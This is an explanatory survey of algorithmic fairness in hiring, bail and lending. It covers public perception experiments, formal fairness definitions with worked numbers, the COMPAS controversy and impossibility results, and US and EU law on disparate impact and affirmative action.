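# Public views on affirmative, discriminatory and fair algorithms

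## Kinds of group treatment and their formal definitions

Employers, courts and lenders use algorithms to score people and recommend who should get a job interview, release on bail or a loan. These algorithms usually learn from records of past human decisions, and they can favour one social group over another even when nobody intended it. *Machine learning fairness notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) describes a system that screened applicants to St George's Hospital Medical School. Its developers built it from records of manual screening, in which assessors had turned down applications with spelling and grammar mistakes. Non-native speakers of English made more of those mistakes, so the system learned to link race, birthplace and address with a lower chance of acceptance. It kept doing so after the applicants' English had improved.

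An affirmative algorithm favours members of historically disadvantaged groups over similar members of other groups. A discriminatory algorithm favours members of historically privileged groups in the same way, and a fair algorithm is equally likely to recommend similar people whatever their group. Researchers have begun to ask members of the public how they judge each kind. Computer scientists also use "fair" in several narrower mathematical senses that often conflict, and lawyers have two older concepts.

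### Three versions of one hiring algorithm

In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) described to American participants an algorithm that scores job applicants on their résumés and cover letters and recommends the high scorers for interview. One paragraph of the description varied. In the affirmative version, the algorithm was more likely to recommend applicants from "historically marginalized groups" than other applicants with similar qualifications. In the discriminatory version, it favored applicants from historically privileged groups over others with similar qualifications. In the fair version, applicants with similar qualifications had the same chance of being recommended regardless of their demographic group. A companion experiment used the same three versions for an algorithm that recommends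 which defendants to release on bail.

The wording doesn't specify a group, so each participant has to imagine one. It also avoids the labels "affirmative" and "discriminatory", which might have swayed people. Participants learn that the algorithm has a preference, but not whether anyone built it in. Someone who dislikes the affirmative version may therefore be objecting to a preference that no employer chose rather than to a deliberate policy.

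Much also depends on the word "similar", which an invented example can make more exact. Suppose that 100 people apply from group A and 100 from group B, the historically disadvantaged group. Fifty applicants from A and thirty from B could do the job well, but the employer sees only scores. With one cut-off for everybody, the algorithm accepts (that is, recommends for interview) 40 qualified and 10 unqualified applicants from A, and 24 qualified and 14 unqualified applicants from B. The employer then lowers the cut-off for B alone until 50 of its applicants are accepted, 27 qualified and 23 unqualified.

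| | Group A | Group B, same cut-off as A | Group B, lower cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Unqualified applicants | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| Qualified and accepted | 40 | 24 | 27 |
| Unqualified and accepted | 10 | 14 | 23 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 38% | 50% |
| Acceptance rate of the qualified | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Acceptance rate of the unqualified | 20% | 20% | 33% |
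| Qualified share of those accepted | 80% | 63% | 54% |

If "similar" means "with the same score", the algorithm is fair with the single cut-off and affirmative with the lower cut-off for B. The lower cut-off benefits 12 applicants from B whose scores lie between the two cut-offs, 3 of whom are qualified. Applicants from A with the same scores are still rejected. Lowering the cut-off for A instead would make the algorithm discriminatory.

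### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their group. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against an individual "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Disparate impact means that a rule which does not mention groups burdens one group more than another. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court interpreted Title VII as banning disparate impact too. The company had required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disqualified Black applicants and employees at a higher rate, and neither was closely related to job performance. The Court held the practice unlawful even though the lower courts had found no intentional discrimination.

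The law does not forbid every disparity. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that the same diploma rule would have been legal if the work had required a diploma. At trial, the plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less impact.

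In the worked example, the single cut-off involves no disparate treatment, at least if the score ignores group labels. But B's selection rate is only 76% of A's (38 divided by 50). *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) mentions an "80% rule" from the legal literature, which compares the two selection rates as a ratio. The single cut-off fails this rule, so the employer would have to defend the score as a measure of what the job requires. The lower cut-off for B corrects the ratio but treats people with equal scores differently because of their group.

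*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) involved an employer in this bind. White firefighters had done better than others on a promotion exam given by the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut. The city threw out the results because keeping them risked a disparate impact claim. The Supreme Court held that discarding them was itself disparate treatment, because the city had no strong basis in evidence for thinking it would lose such a claim.

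The legal status of disparate impact is now in dispute. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) is an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the US executive branch on law from within the Justice Department. It relies heavily on *Ricci* and concludes that the disparate impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional. It argues that liability for effects alone, whatever the employer's likely intent, pushes employers into decisions based on race, and that a disparity should count only as evidence of probable intentional discrimination. Three weeks later, the EEOC voted to rescind its rule on voluntary affirmative action plans, according to the law firm Hinckley Allen's briefing *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape*. A proposal to withdraw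 the hiring guidelines has also gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

Disparate impact claims are still available. Djuric (2026), in *US federal*, notes that the opinion is not binding and does not shield employers from liability. Another law firm's briefing, Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines*, adds that disparate impact survives in federal law unless Congress amends Title VII or the Supreme Court overrules itself. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the doctrine in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* as one of the few existing ways to hold employers to account for automated screening. Burrows thinks the old test for any screening device, whether it measures what the job requires, still applies to a machine that scores résumés.

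The hiring and bail experiments examine treatment but not impact. Lima and colleagues described an outright preference between similar people so that participants would not have to work out whether a neutral-looking rule burdens one group more. They also acknowledge that most real cases of algorithmic discrimination would not count as disparate treatment under American law, which requires intent.

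### The definitions used in machine learning

D = 1 means that the algorithm recommends an applicant, and Y = 1 means that the applicant is actually qualified. G is the applicant's group, and S is the score. P(D = 1 | G = B) is the probability that the algorithm recommends a member of group B, which is 38% with the single cut-off.

**Group-blindness** means that changing the group label and nothing else never changes the decision. If x stands for all the other information about an applicant and d for the decision rule, then

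d(x, A) = d(x, B) for every x.

"Anti-classification", also called "fairness through unawareness", requires that a decision rule make no use of the group label. The single cut-off satisfies this requirement as long as the score also ignores the label, while the lower cut-off for B violates it. The requirement is easy to check but also easy to get round, because other inputs can reveal the group. *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning* (Ritov, Sun and Zhao, 2017) gives the example of car insurers who charge more in mostly minority neighbourhoods. The insurers cite a higher risk of accidents there, but consumer advocates suspect that the postcode is a proxy for race.

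**Demographic parity** looks only at results. Each group must receive the favourable decision at the same rate:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B).

The single cut-off fails this requirement (50% against 38%), and the lower cut-off for B meets it. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) presented the same requirement to lay people as a hiring rule under which women's share of job offers should equal their share of applicants, and likewise for men.

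Hardt and colleagues have two objections to demographic parity. First, it permits an employer to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the selection rates match. In the example, the employer could pick 50 people from group B at random. About 15 of them would be qualified, and the selection rates would still be equal. Second, it rules out a perfect algorithm whenever the groups differ in their share of qualified people. An algorithm that accepted exactly the qualified applicants would take 50 from A and 30 from B, which violates demographic parity.

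That second complaint holds only if the record of who is qualified can be trusted. The worked example stipulates who is qualified, but a real hiring algorithm that learns from past decisions has, at best, a record of whom earlier recruiters thought qualified. Makhlouf and colleagues recommend demographic parity for this situation, where flawed or biased measurement has made the labels unreliable.

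**Equal opportunity**, in the technical sense that Hardt and colleagues gave it, compares qualified people only:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B).

With the single cut-off, a qualified applicant has an 80% chance of being accepted in either group. With the lower cut-off, the chance is 80% in A and 90% in B. Equal opportunity does not depend on how unqualified applicants are treated. In one of Makhlouf and colleagues' invented datasets, an employer accepts one of two qualified women and one of two qualified men, so equal opportunity holds, even though the employer also accepts 94 unqualified men and no unqualified women.

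**Equalized odds** closes this gap by making the same demand of the unqualified:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0.

The single cut-off satisfies equalized odds because it accepts 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones in both groups. The lower cut-off fails on both rates, accepting 90% of B's qualified applicants and 33% of its unqualified ones. A perfectly accurate algorithm always satisfies equalized odds, which is a large part of the definition's appeal. The usual objection is that equalized odds can leave an existing gap between groups unchanged. In an example from Makhlouf and colleagues, 16 of 20 men and 2 of 20 women are qualified. An employer with 9 jobs satisfies equalized odds by hiring 8 of the qualified men and 1 of the qualified women. Makhlouf and colleagues leave open whether this is a fault in the definition or a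 separate problem about how to remedy unfairness.

The numbers in the table are also simpler than real data would be, because a single cut-off satisfies equalized odds. Corbett-Davies and Goel stress that error rates under a single cut-off generally differ between groups. To restore equalized odds, Hardt and colleagues adjust the decision rule afterwards by giving each group its own cut-off, sometimes with an element of chance. An employer who does this has to use the group label, and so gives up group-blindness to get equal error rates.

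**Calibration** concerns what a score means. Among people with the same score, the same proportion should turn out to be qualified in every group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) for every score s.

Suppose a recruiter sees only "recommended" or "not recommended". Under the single cut-off, a recommended applicant has an 80% chance of being qualified if they are from A and 63% if they are from B, so this two-valued score is not calibrated. The finer score behind it could still be calibrated if B's recommended applicants cluster closer to the cut-off than A's. When groups differ in their share of qualified people, no imperfect two-valued score can both be calibrated and satisfy equalized odds, a conflict best known from the dispute over criminal risk scores.

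Ignoring group membership can make a model miscalibrated. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) estimated diabetes risk from health survey data on 18,000 Americans, once with race and ethnicity among the inputs and once without. It treated screening as worthwhile above a risk of 1.5%. Among Asian patients whose risk the blind model put at 1.15%, close to 2% had diabetes, so the model would have wrongly advised them against screening. It also tended to overestimate risk for White patients. The model with race and ethnicity made neither error. That model is group-aware, but it uses the label to predict better and applies the same threshold to every patient. The lower cut-off for group B is group-aware in the other sense, because it uses the label to favour a group.

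Calibration doesn't guarantee decent treatment either. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to lend less to minority applicants, so it scores everyone by neighbourhood and ignores income and credit history. If minority and majority applicants in each neighbourhood default at similar rates, the score is calibrated. The bank can still use it to refuse creditworthy people who live in areas with high default rates.

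**Conditional parity** requires equal chances for people who share some chosen characteristic Z:

P(D = 1 | Z = z, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Z = z, G = B) for every value z.

Ritov and colleagues propose conditional parity as the general form of most of the other definitions. With no characteristic at all, it becomes demographic parity, and with true qualification as the characteristic, it becomes equalized odds. It is more naturally used with a characteristic that the employer can observe, such as a degree. Suppose 50 applicants from A and 20 from B have a degree, and the single cut-off accepts 70% of graduates and 30% of non-graduates in each group. It then accepts 35 graduates and 15 non-graduates from A, and 14 graduates and 24 non-graduates from B, which gives the totals of 50 and 38 in the table. Conditional parity holds, and the whole gap in selection rates comes from the difference in degrees.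 It must fail under the lower cut-off, which accepts 50 applicants from B, because A's rates would accept only 38 of them.

That excuses the gap only if the degree is a legitimate factor to consider, which the formula cannot determine. The standard example, retold by Ritov and colleagues, is graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Within departments, however, there was a small bias in favour of women, who had tended to apply to the more competitive ones. Using department as Z therefore reverses the direction of the gap. Where postcodes track race, using postcode as Z makes the test nearly worthless. The fair hiring vignette, with its "similar qualifications", comes closest to conditional parity, though each participant has to decide what counts as a qualification.

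### How experiments measure public views

Most of the evidence on public views comes from vignette experiments, in which researchers write a short description, vary one element of it, randomly assign each participant to one version and compare the average answers. Lima and colleagues analysed answers from 598 people who read about hiring and 595 who read about bail. Each participant read about an affirmative, discriminatory or fair algorithm, or read a basic description that did not mention groups. Participants then rated the algorithm's fairness and objectivity, their trust in it and their support for it. Because the versions were randomly assigned, a clear difference between the averages is good evidence that the wording caused it. Differences between liberals and conservatives, or between racial groups, do not provide the same evidence of cause, because researchers cannot randomly assign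 people to those groups.

The participants are mostly members of online panels who answer for pay. Those in the hiring and bail experiments all lived in the United States, about two thirds were White, and on average they leaned slightly liberal. Samples like this can show that people rate one description more favourably than another, but they are a poor guide to what percentage of a country holds a view. Saha and colleagues considered census figures for education and ethnicity when recruiting, but still warn that members of web panels are more comfortable with technology than the general population and that some answer carelessly. Careless answers should be about equally common in every version, so they distort comparisons less than totals. Participants may also give the answer that looks respectable, particularly when the algorithm openly favours the privileged, and rating an algorithm on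 a screen is different from reacting after losing a job to it. There is little evidence from outside the West. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies of how people perceive the fairness of algorithms, of which 23 came from the United States, one from South Korea and one from China.

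## Three views of fair group treatment

In the hiring example, the employer could use one cut-off for everybody or a lower cut-off for group B. Some people would keep the single cut-off because they think an employer should never look at the group label. Others would accept whatever cut-offs make selection rates or error rates equal across groups. Still others would lower the cut-off for B because of how employers and governments treated its members in the past. All of them call their own rule fair, so the word covers more here than equal chances for similar people.

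Much of the vocabulary for this dispute comes from American constitutional law. The Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws, and *The Strange Career of Antisubordination* (Driver, 2024) describes two readings of it. On the anticlassification reading, government may not sort people by race. On the antisubordination reading, government may not keep a racial group in an inferior position, but it may sort people by race for other purposes. The segregated schools that the Supreme Court struck down in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) violated the clause on both readings, because they separated children by race and implied that Black children were inferior. Only the anticlassification reading forbids affirmative action, which takes race into account to help a disadvantaged group.

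### Decisions should ignore group membership

On this view, an employer should judge applicants on what they have done and can do. People don't choose their race or sex, and neither determines whether they can do the job. An employer who gives extra points for group membership rejects someone else for a reason they couldn't have changed by working harder. In *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, Nyarko, Goel and Sommers quote a constitutional version of this view from Justice Clarence Thomas, who wrote in 1995 that the state must treat people "as individuals", whatever their race, ethnicity or religion.

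Supporters also doubt that officials can tell good uses of race from bad ones. When too many students wanted the same Seattle public school, the district used race as a tie-breaker, picking students who brought the school closer to the district's racial balance. The aim was integration, and the tie-breaker could help or hurt a student of any race, but the Supreme Court rejected it in 2007. The Court said of the attempt to separate benign classifications from harmful ones that "history should teach greater humility". Driver's history gives this warning some support, because it shows that judges who ask whether a policy subordinates anyone can get the answer badly wrong. The Court upheld segregated railway carriages in *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896) and the forced removal of Japanese Americans in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), and in both opinions it at least purported to take subordination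 into account.

Anticlassification covers accurate generalisations as well as prejudice. *Affirmative Algorithms* (Ho and Xiang, 2020) collects the legal cases. One state set a higher minimum drinking age for men than for women, and defended it with figures showing that 2% of young men had been arrested for drunk driving, against 0.18% of young women. The Supreme Court found this insufficient. The Court also refused to let a pension plan charge women more, although they lived about five years longer than men. Justice Thurgood Marshall later wrote that separate pension tables for men and women break employment law even if they predict lifespans correctly. Every predictive algorithm generalises from the people in its records to new people, but anticlassification forbids decision-makers to use generalisations by race or sex.

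Driver associates the anticlassification reading overwhelmingly with constitutional conservatives, but group-blindness has much broader support among people who build and study algorithms. Nyarko and colleagues found that they mostly argue about whether removing race and sex from the inputs is enough, or designers must also remove stand-ins such as postcodes.

The main problem with ignoring the group label is that the same fact can predict different things for different groups. Ho and Xiang imagine a technology company that predicts job performance partly from the number of optional computer science courses an applicant took. Minority students felt alienated in those courses and took fewer of them, so the number predicts performance well for majority applicants but is almost useless for minority applicants. A model that ignores the label gives the courses a lot of weight for everyone and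 rejects minority applicants who would have done well. A model that uses the label can give the courses less weight for minority applicants, which makes it more accurate and, by many definitions, fairer.

The diabetes example from Chohlas-Wood and colleagues has the same structure but uses real data. Their blind model would deny nearly 14% of Asian patients a screening they could expect to benefit from, and send about 9% of White patients to one that was not worthwhile. A blind model still generalises, but it can't adjust when a pattern that holds for most people fails for one group.

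Defenders of blindness can answer that a group's own record may be distorted, and that a group-aware model then passes the distortion on. Ho and Xiang give the example of *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk tool that scored men and women separately. Women have lower recorded rates of reoffending, so a single scale would overestimate their risk if the records are accurate. But if courts have leniently convicted fewer women for the same conduct, the separate scale builds that leniency into every future score, while a single scale might partly correct it. Nobody can tell from the prediction data alone whether women reoffend less or are just convicted less.

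A defender can also say that the technology company should find a better measure than course counts and apply it to everyone. That is good advice where a better measure exists, but the doctor deciding whom to screen for diabetes may not have one. A strict anticlassificationist then has to accept the missed diagnoses that result from the rule.

### Results or mistakes should be equal across groups

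Applicants can rarely see how an algorithm works, but anyone with the records can count whom it accepts and whom it misjudges, so some people judge it by those counts. The case for equal results rests on what lawyers call substantive equality. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) explains that equal treatment will not produce equal outcomes for people who start worse off because of past injustice. The case for equal mistakes is easier to make where a mistake takes away someone's liberty, and its best-known example is the risk score COMPAS.

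COMPAS scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Its maker, Northpointe, bases the score on a questionnaire and does not use race as an input. Journalists at ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and checked who was arrested for a new offence within two years. The table gives the results from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which counts medium and high scores as "higher risk".

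| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share who reoffended (the base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Labelled low risk, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be labeled "higher risk", and White reoffenders were more likely than Black ones to be labeled low risk. Northpointe pointed to the bottom row, where the label means roughly the same thing for both groups. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also defended COMPAS in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, arguing that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and failed to show racial bias.

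*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that a processing error in ProPublica's data had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error also affected the share of "higher risk" people who reoffended, but it hardly changed the error rates at the centre of the complaint. Some critics wanted a stricter cut-off for "higher risk", but *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found that a large gap in error rates remained with that cut-off too.

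#### Why the two standards conflict

Chouldechova showed that no imperfect tool could meet both sides' demands. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, with the base rates in the table. In both groups, the tool labels 63% of reoffenders higher risk, and 61% of the people with that label reoffend.

Of the 1,000 Black defendants, 510 reoffend, and the tool labels 321 of them. Those 321 must make up 61% of all Black defendants with the label, so the tool also labels 205 who do not reoffend, which is 42% of the 490 non-reoffenders. Of the 1,000 White defendants, 390 reoffend, and the tool labels 246 of them. It also labels 157 who do not reoffend, which is 26% of the 610 non-reoffenders. The tool treats the two groups identically on both of the measures held fixed, and the gap of 16 percentage points comes entirely from the base rates.

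In general, if p is the base rate, PPV is the share of labelled people who reoffend, FNR is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses, and FPR is the share of non-reoffenders whom it labels higher risk, then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have different base rates (p) but the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR), their false positive rates (FPR) must differ. A designer can equalise FPR by letting PPV or FNR differ, but can equalise all three only if the tool makes no false accusations.

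Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that can take many values. They asked for calibration in each group and for the average score to be the same in both groups, both among reoffenders and among non-reoffenders. A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

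The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let x be the average score of reoffenders and y the average score of non-reoffenders, with scores written as probabilities. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate, so

px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x).

With a base rate of 51%, y must be 1.04 times (1 − x). With a base rate of 39%, it must be 0.64 times (1 − x). The same x and y can satisfy both equations only if x is 1 and y is 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that all three conditions can nearly hold only when one of the two exceptions nearly holds. The result applies to any method of assigning scores, so replacing the algorithm with a human judge would not avoid it.

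#### Which standard matters more

The theorem leaves open which condition to give up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* sets out the main philosophical positions. Brian Hedden argues that calibration is the only common statistical measure that fairness requires. If a score of 7 meant a 60% risk for one group and a 40% risk for another, a judge who read it the same way for both would be treating people differently because of their group. Lily Hu objects that a score calibrated for Black and White defendants may not be calibrated for other groups they belong to, such as men and women or young and old. Only a score that predicts every outcome perfectly is calibrated for every possible group.

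Among those who favor equal mistakes, Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King think fairness requires equal care for each group. They look at how many false alarms a tool produces for each reoffender it misses. In the Broward County data, there are 805 false alarms and 532 misses among Black defendants, a ratio of about 1.5, and 349 false alarms and 461 misses among White defendants, a ratio of about 0.8. Babic and Johnson King consider this difference evidence of unfairness, though not conclusive evidence.

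Chouldechova calculated how such a gap in false alarm rates could affect sentences. In her simplest model, everyone with a high score gets the longest penalty and everyone else gets the shortest. The average difference in penalties between two groups of non-reoffenders is then the difference between the longest and shortest penalties, multiplied by the gap in false alarm rates. If the penalties were 12 months and nothing, Black non-reoffenders would get about 2.6 months more than White non-reoffenders on average, based on ProPublica's figures.

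Chohlas-Wood and colleagues make the best argument against requiring equal results or equal error rates, which is that doing so can hurt people in every group. If a clinic used their diabetes model to screen everyone above a 1.5% risk, it would screen 76% of White patients and 93% of Asian patients. To equalise those rates, it would have to lower the threshold to about 1% for White patients and raise it to about 2.5% for Asian patients. Many White patients would then be tested needlessly, while many Asian patients would miss a useful test. Equalising the share of diabetics whom the clinic misses would lead to almost the same thresholds and the same harms.

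A supporter of equal mistakes can reply that a clinic screens patients for their own good, while a court detains defendants to protect other people. It is therefore reasonable to ask how the burden of false alarms falls across groups. This rebuts the diabetes analogy, but the trade-off remains, because unequal thresholds in court would mean detaining some lower-risk people from one group and releasing higher-risk people from another.

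Some critics reject the choice itself. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2021) argues that the conflict looks inescapable only to people who examine one decision in isolation. Green wants reformers to ask what social conditions produce the different base rates and how the decision affects people. The consequences of a score can be changed. Chouldechova mentions a federal tool whose high scores are meant to direct people towards help in avoiding another offence. With such a tool, a false alarm gives someone support they didn't need, so the gap in false alarms matters much less.

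### Algorithms may favour groups wronged in the past

President Lyndon Johnson gave the classic argument for affirmative action in a 1965 speech. He said that you cannot free someone who has spent years in chains, bring them to the starting line of a race and believe you have been completely fair. The legal theorist Owen Fiss applied this idea to the Equal Protection Clause in 1976. He read the clause as prohibiting laws and practices that worsen or perpetuate the low position of a specially disadvantaged group, and therefore as permitting policies that reduce that group's disadvantage, even if they mention race. Driver describes this reading as the central pillar of modern legal liberalism.

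The argument now also applies to algorithms because they learn from the records of an unequal society. Davis and colleagues (2021) call their version algorithmic reparation. They argue that designers should assume that the surrounding institutions are unequal and build tools that help undo the harm. So and colleagues (2022) apply the idea to American mortgages. Lenders consider an applicant's wealth, and decades of housing discrimination kept many Black families from building any. A lender that ignores this history can turn down those families' descendants even if it treats applicants with equal finances equally. Lima and colleagues summarise practical suggestions from this work, including using algorithms to estimate the cost of housing reparations and to direct lending programmes towards redressing past discrimination.

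Ho and Xiang address a narrower, legal problem. Most methods for making algorithms fairer use race or sex at some stage, so American courts may treat them as affirmative action. Ho and Xiang found a justification that courts already accepted in cases about government contracts. A city that has discriminated against minority-owned firms may favour them to repair the damage, but it needs a "strong basis in evidence". It has to compare the share of qualified firms that are minority-owned with the share of contracts they receive, and rule out other explanations. The preference must also be proportionate to the damage.

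Ho and Xiang illustrate this with the University of Michigan, which used to give minority applicants 20 extra points on a 150-point scale. Suppose the university found that its preference for the children of alumni had set minority applicants back by 20 points on average. The extra 20 points would then repair a harm that the university had caused. A software developer could use the same reasoning to decide how large a correction to make, which most technical definitions of fairness leave to the developer's discretion. But as Ho and Xiang acknowledge, an employer whose algorithm reflects discrimination by schools, landlords or another company may have no harm of its own to repair.

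Some of these adjustments may not favour anyone. Weerts and colleagues point out that a recruiter may see ambition and self-confidence more readily in men than in women. A model trained on that recruiter's decisions will underrate women, and raising women's scores brings them closer to the women's true qualifications. Weerts and colleagues count this as avoiding discrimination. An adjustment that goes beyond the recruiter's error, and makes up for worse schooling or interrupted careers, is closer to affirmative action. The two can look identical in the data, since both raise women's scores, so people who disagree about how biased recruiters are will disagree about which one they are looking at. In *Race-Aware Algorithms*, Kim (2022) likewise questions whether taking race into account to prevent bias should count as discrimination against White people.

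Many opponents of affirmative action appeal to antisubordination themselves, arguing that the policy subordinates the people it is supposed to help. Justice William O. Douglas, a liberal, wrote in 1974 that preferential admissions put a "stamp of inferiority" on Black and brown students by suggesting that they could not succeed on merit, and Thomas has made the same argument repeatedly. Derrick Bell, who was far from conservative, wrote in 1979 that the programmes led people to suspect minority applicants of incompetence.

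Fiss replied that he doubted anyone really believed that preferential admission to law school lowered the status of Black people as a group. Driver thinks this reply dismisses the objection much too quickly, and complains that later scholars mostly ignored it. A better reply would compare the stigma of preferential admission with the stigma a group suffers when it is largely missing from law schools and well-paid jobs. Which stigma is worse depends partly on what other people think when they see an affirmative policy, which surveys can help measure.

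Another objection is that when a company gives its one job to a member of a disadvantaged group, a similar applicant from another group loses out, and that applicant may never have wronged anybody. Supporters usually reply that the lost advantage was a product of the old injustice, which is more convincing about groups than about a particular applicant who grew up poor. Siegel (2011), in *From Colorblindness to Antibalkanization*, found a related concern among the Supreme Court's swing Justices, who had voted both for and against race-conscious policies because they worried about social division. Ho and Xiang add that vague, "holistic" preferences may cause less resentment than explicit ones because rejected applicants cannot tell whether the preference is why they were rejected. An algorithm that gives a fixed number of points makes the preference explicit.

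### One proposal, step by step

In *Affirmative Algorithms*, which shares its title with Ho and Xiang's paper, Zhang (2022) proposes lowering Black defendants' scores on the risk tools that courts use before trial. Lima and colleagues describe this as lowering scores for over-policed groups. Zhang thinks biased policing inflates Black arrest rates, but she would lower the scores even if the arrest data were perfect.

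Her argument starts from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's theory of relational equality, which holds that a society is equal when its members can deal with each other as equals. To do so, everyone needs basic capabilities: food, shelter and safety as human beings; education and a choice of work as participants in the economy; and standing and a vote as citizens.

Pretrial detention can limit those capabilities. A defendant may spend between 5 and 200 days in jail, at risk of assault and illness, and may lose a job or a home. Detained defendants plead guilty almost three times faster than released ones, and a conviction makes work harder to find. Many detainees cannot vote in practice because they have no access to forms or polling places.

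Zhang then argues that in neighbourhoods where many people are already in jail, each further detention does additional damage to families, churches and the networks through which people find work. Majority-Black neighbourhoods have disproportionately high incarceration rates, so she concludes that the same number of mistaken detentions does more harm there, and that equal error rates would not be enough for fairness.

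To make the adjustment, a court slightly lowers the existing tool's scores for Black defendants or applies a more lenient threshold to them. ProPublica's figures can illustrate the effect, although they cover two years and not just the time before trial. Suppose the change moved 100 Black defendants from "higher risk" to "low risk", and half of them reoffended. Among Black defendants, the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labeled higher risk would fall from 45% to 42%, and the share of reoffenders wrongly labeled low risk would rise from 28% to 31%.

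Zhang accepts those extra misses until new crime threatens people's safety enough to damage their basic capabilities, and she would leave the exact trade-off to local democratic decisions. Before that point, she would release some Black defendants even if the court was certain that they would commit a minor offence.

The obvious worry is that the victims of those offences may live in the same neighbourhoods. Zhang replies that most offences before trial are non-violent, and cites a figure from Washington, D.C., where 1% of released defendants committed a violent offence. She also cites evidence that detaining low- and moderate-risk people is associated with more crime later. The Washington figure supports her proposal less than it seems to, because it describes people whom courts chose to release, while her proposal concerns people whom courts would otherwise have detained.

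Race is also only a rough guide to the harm Zhang describes. Adjusting by race would lower the score of a Black defendant from a wealthy suburb, but not that of a White defendant from a neighbourhood with many people in jail. Zhang allows that her argument might extend to other communities based on their incarceration rates. Adjusting by neighbourhood would fit that part of her argument better, though it would not address the stigma that links Black people in particular with crime.

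### What American and European law allow

American law has moved sharply towards anticlassification. On June 29, 2023, in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Driver quotes the ruling's central line: "Eliminating racial discrimination means eliminating all of it." A university may still consider applicants' accounts of how race affected their lives, if it ties those accounts to a quality such as determination.

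Before the ruling, universities could treat race as one flexible factor in pursuing a diverse student body. Ho and Xiang had already argued that this was little use for algorithms, because the Court had rejected Michigan's fixed 20 points and any preference in an algorithm has a definite size. They preferred to justify the use of race as a remedy for discrimination. That option is narrower now, but the 2023 opinion still recognised repairing specific, identified, unlawful discrimination as a possible justification. A government agency would need strong evidence of such discrimination, so Zhang's proposal, which rests on the condition of society as a whole, would almost certainly fail.

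Title VII covers private employers. The Supreme Court has interpreted it to allow voluntary affirmative action plans if they respond to a "manifest imbalance" in the workforce, are temporary, and do not unnecessarily harm other workers. But the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from adjusting employment test scores or using different cut-offs for them by race or sex. If a court treated a résumé score as such a test, the lower cut-off for group B would be illegal.

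Federal policy has since turned against affirmative action in employment as well. In January 2025, Executive Order 14173 revoked the 1965 order that required federal contractors to practise it. In June 2025, the Supreme Court held unanimously in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* that members of majority groups do not need extra evidence to bring a discrimination claim under Title VII. The EEOC voted in 2026 to rescind its rule on voluntary plans, removing official guidance that employers had relied on, although an agency vote cannot overturn the Court's decisions.

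EU law uses the term positive action for measures that make up for past disadvantage, from targeted advertising and training to quotas. It permits member states to adopt them but, with an exception for disabled people, does not require it. Weerts and colleagues trace the limits through cases about women's employment:

- In *Kalanke*, a German employer automatically preferred a woman to an equally qualified man because women were under-represented at that level. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled this unlawful.
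- In *Marschall*, the employer had a similar rule but considered each candidate's circumstances, which could tip the balance towards a man. The Court accepted it.
- In *Abrahamsson*, a university could appoint a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man. The Court rejected this.

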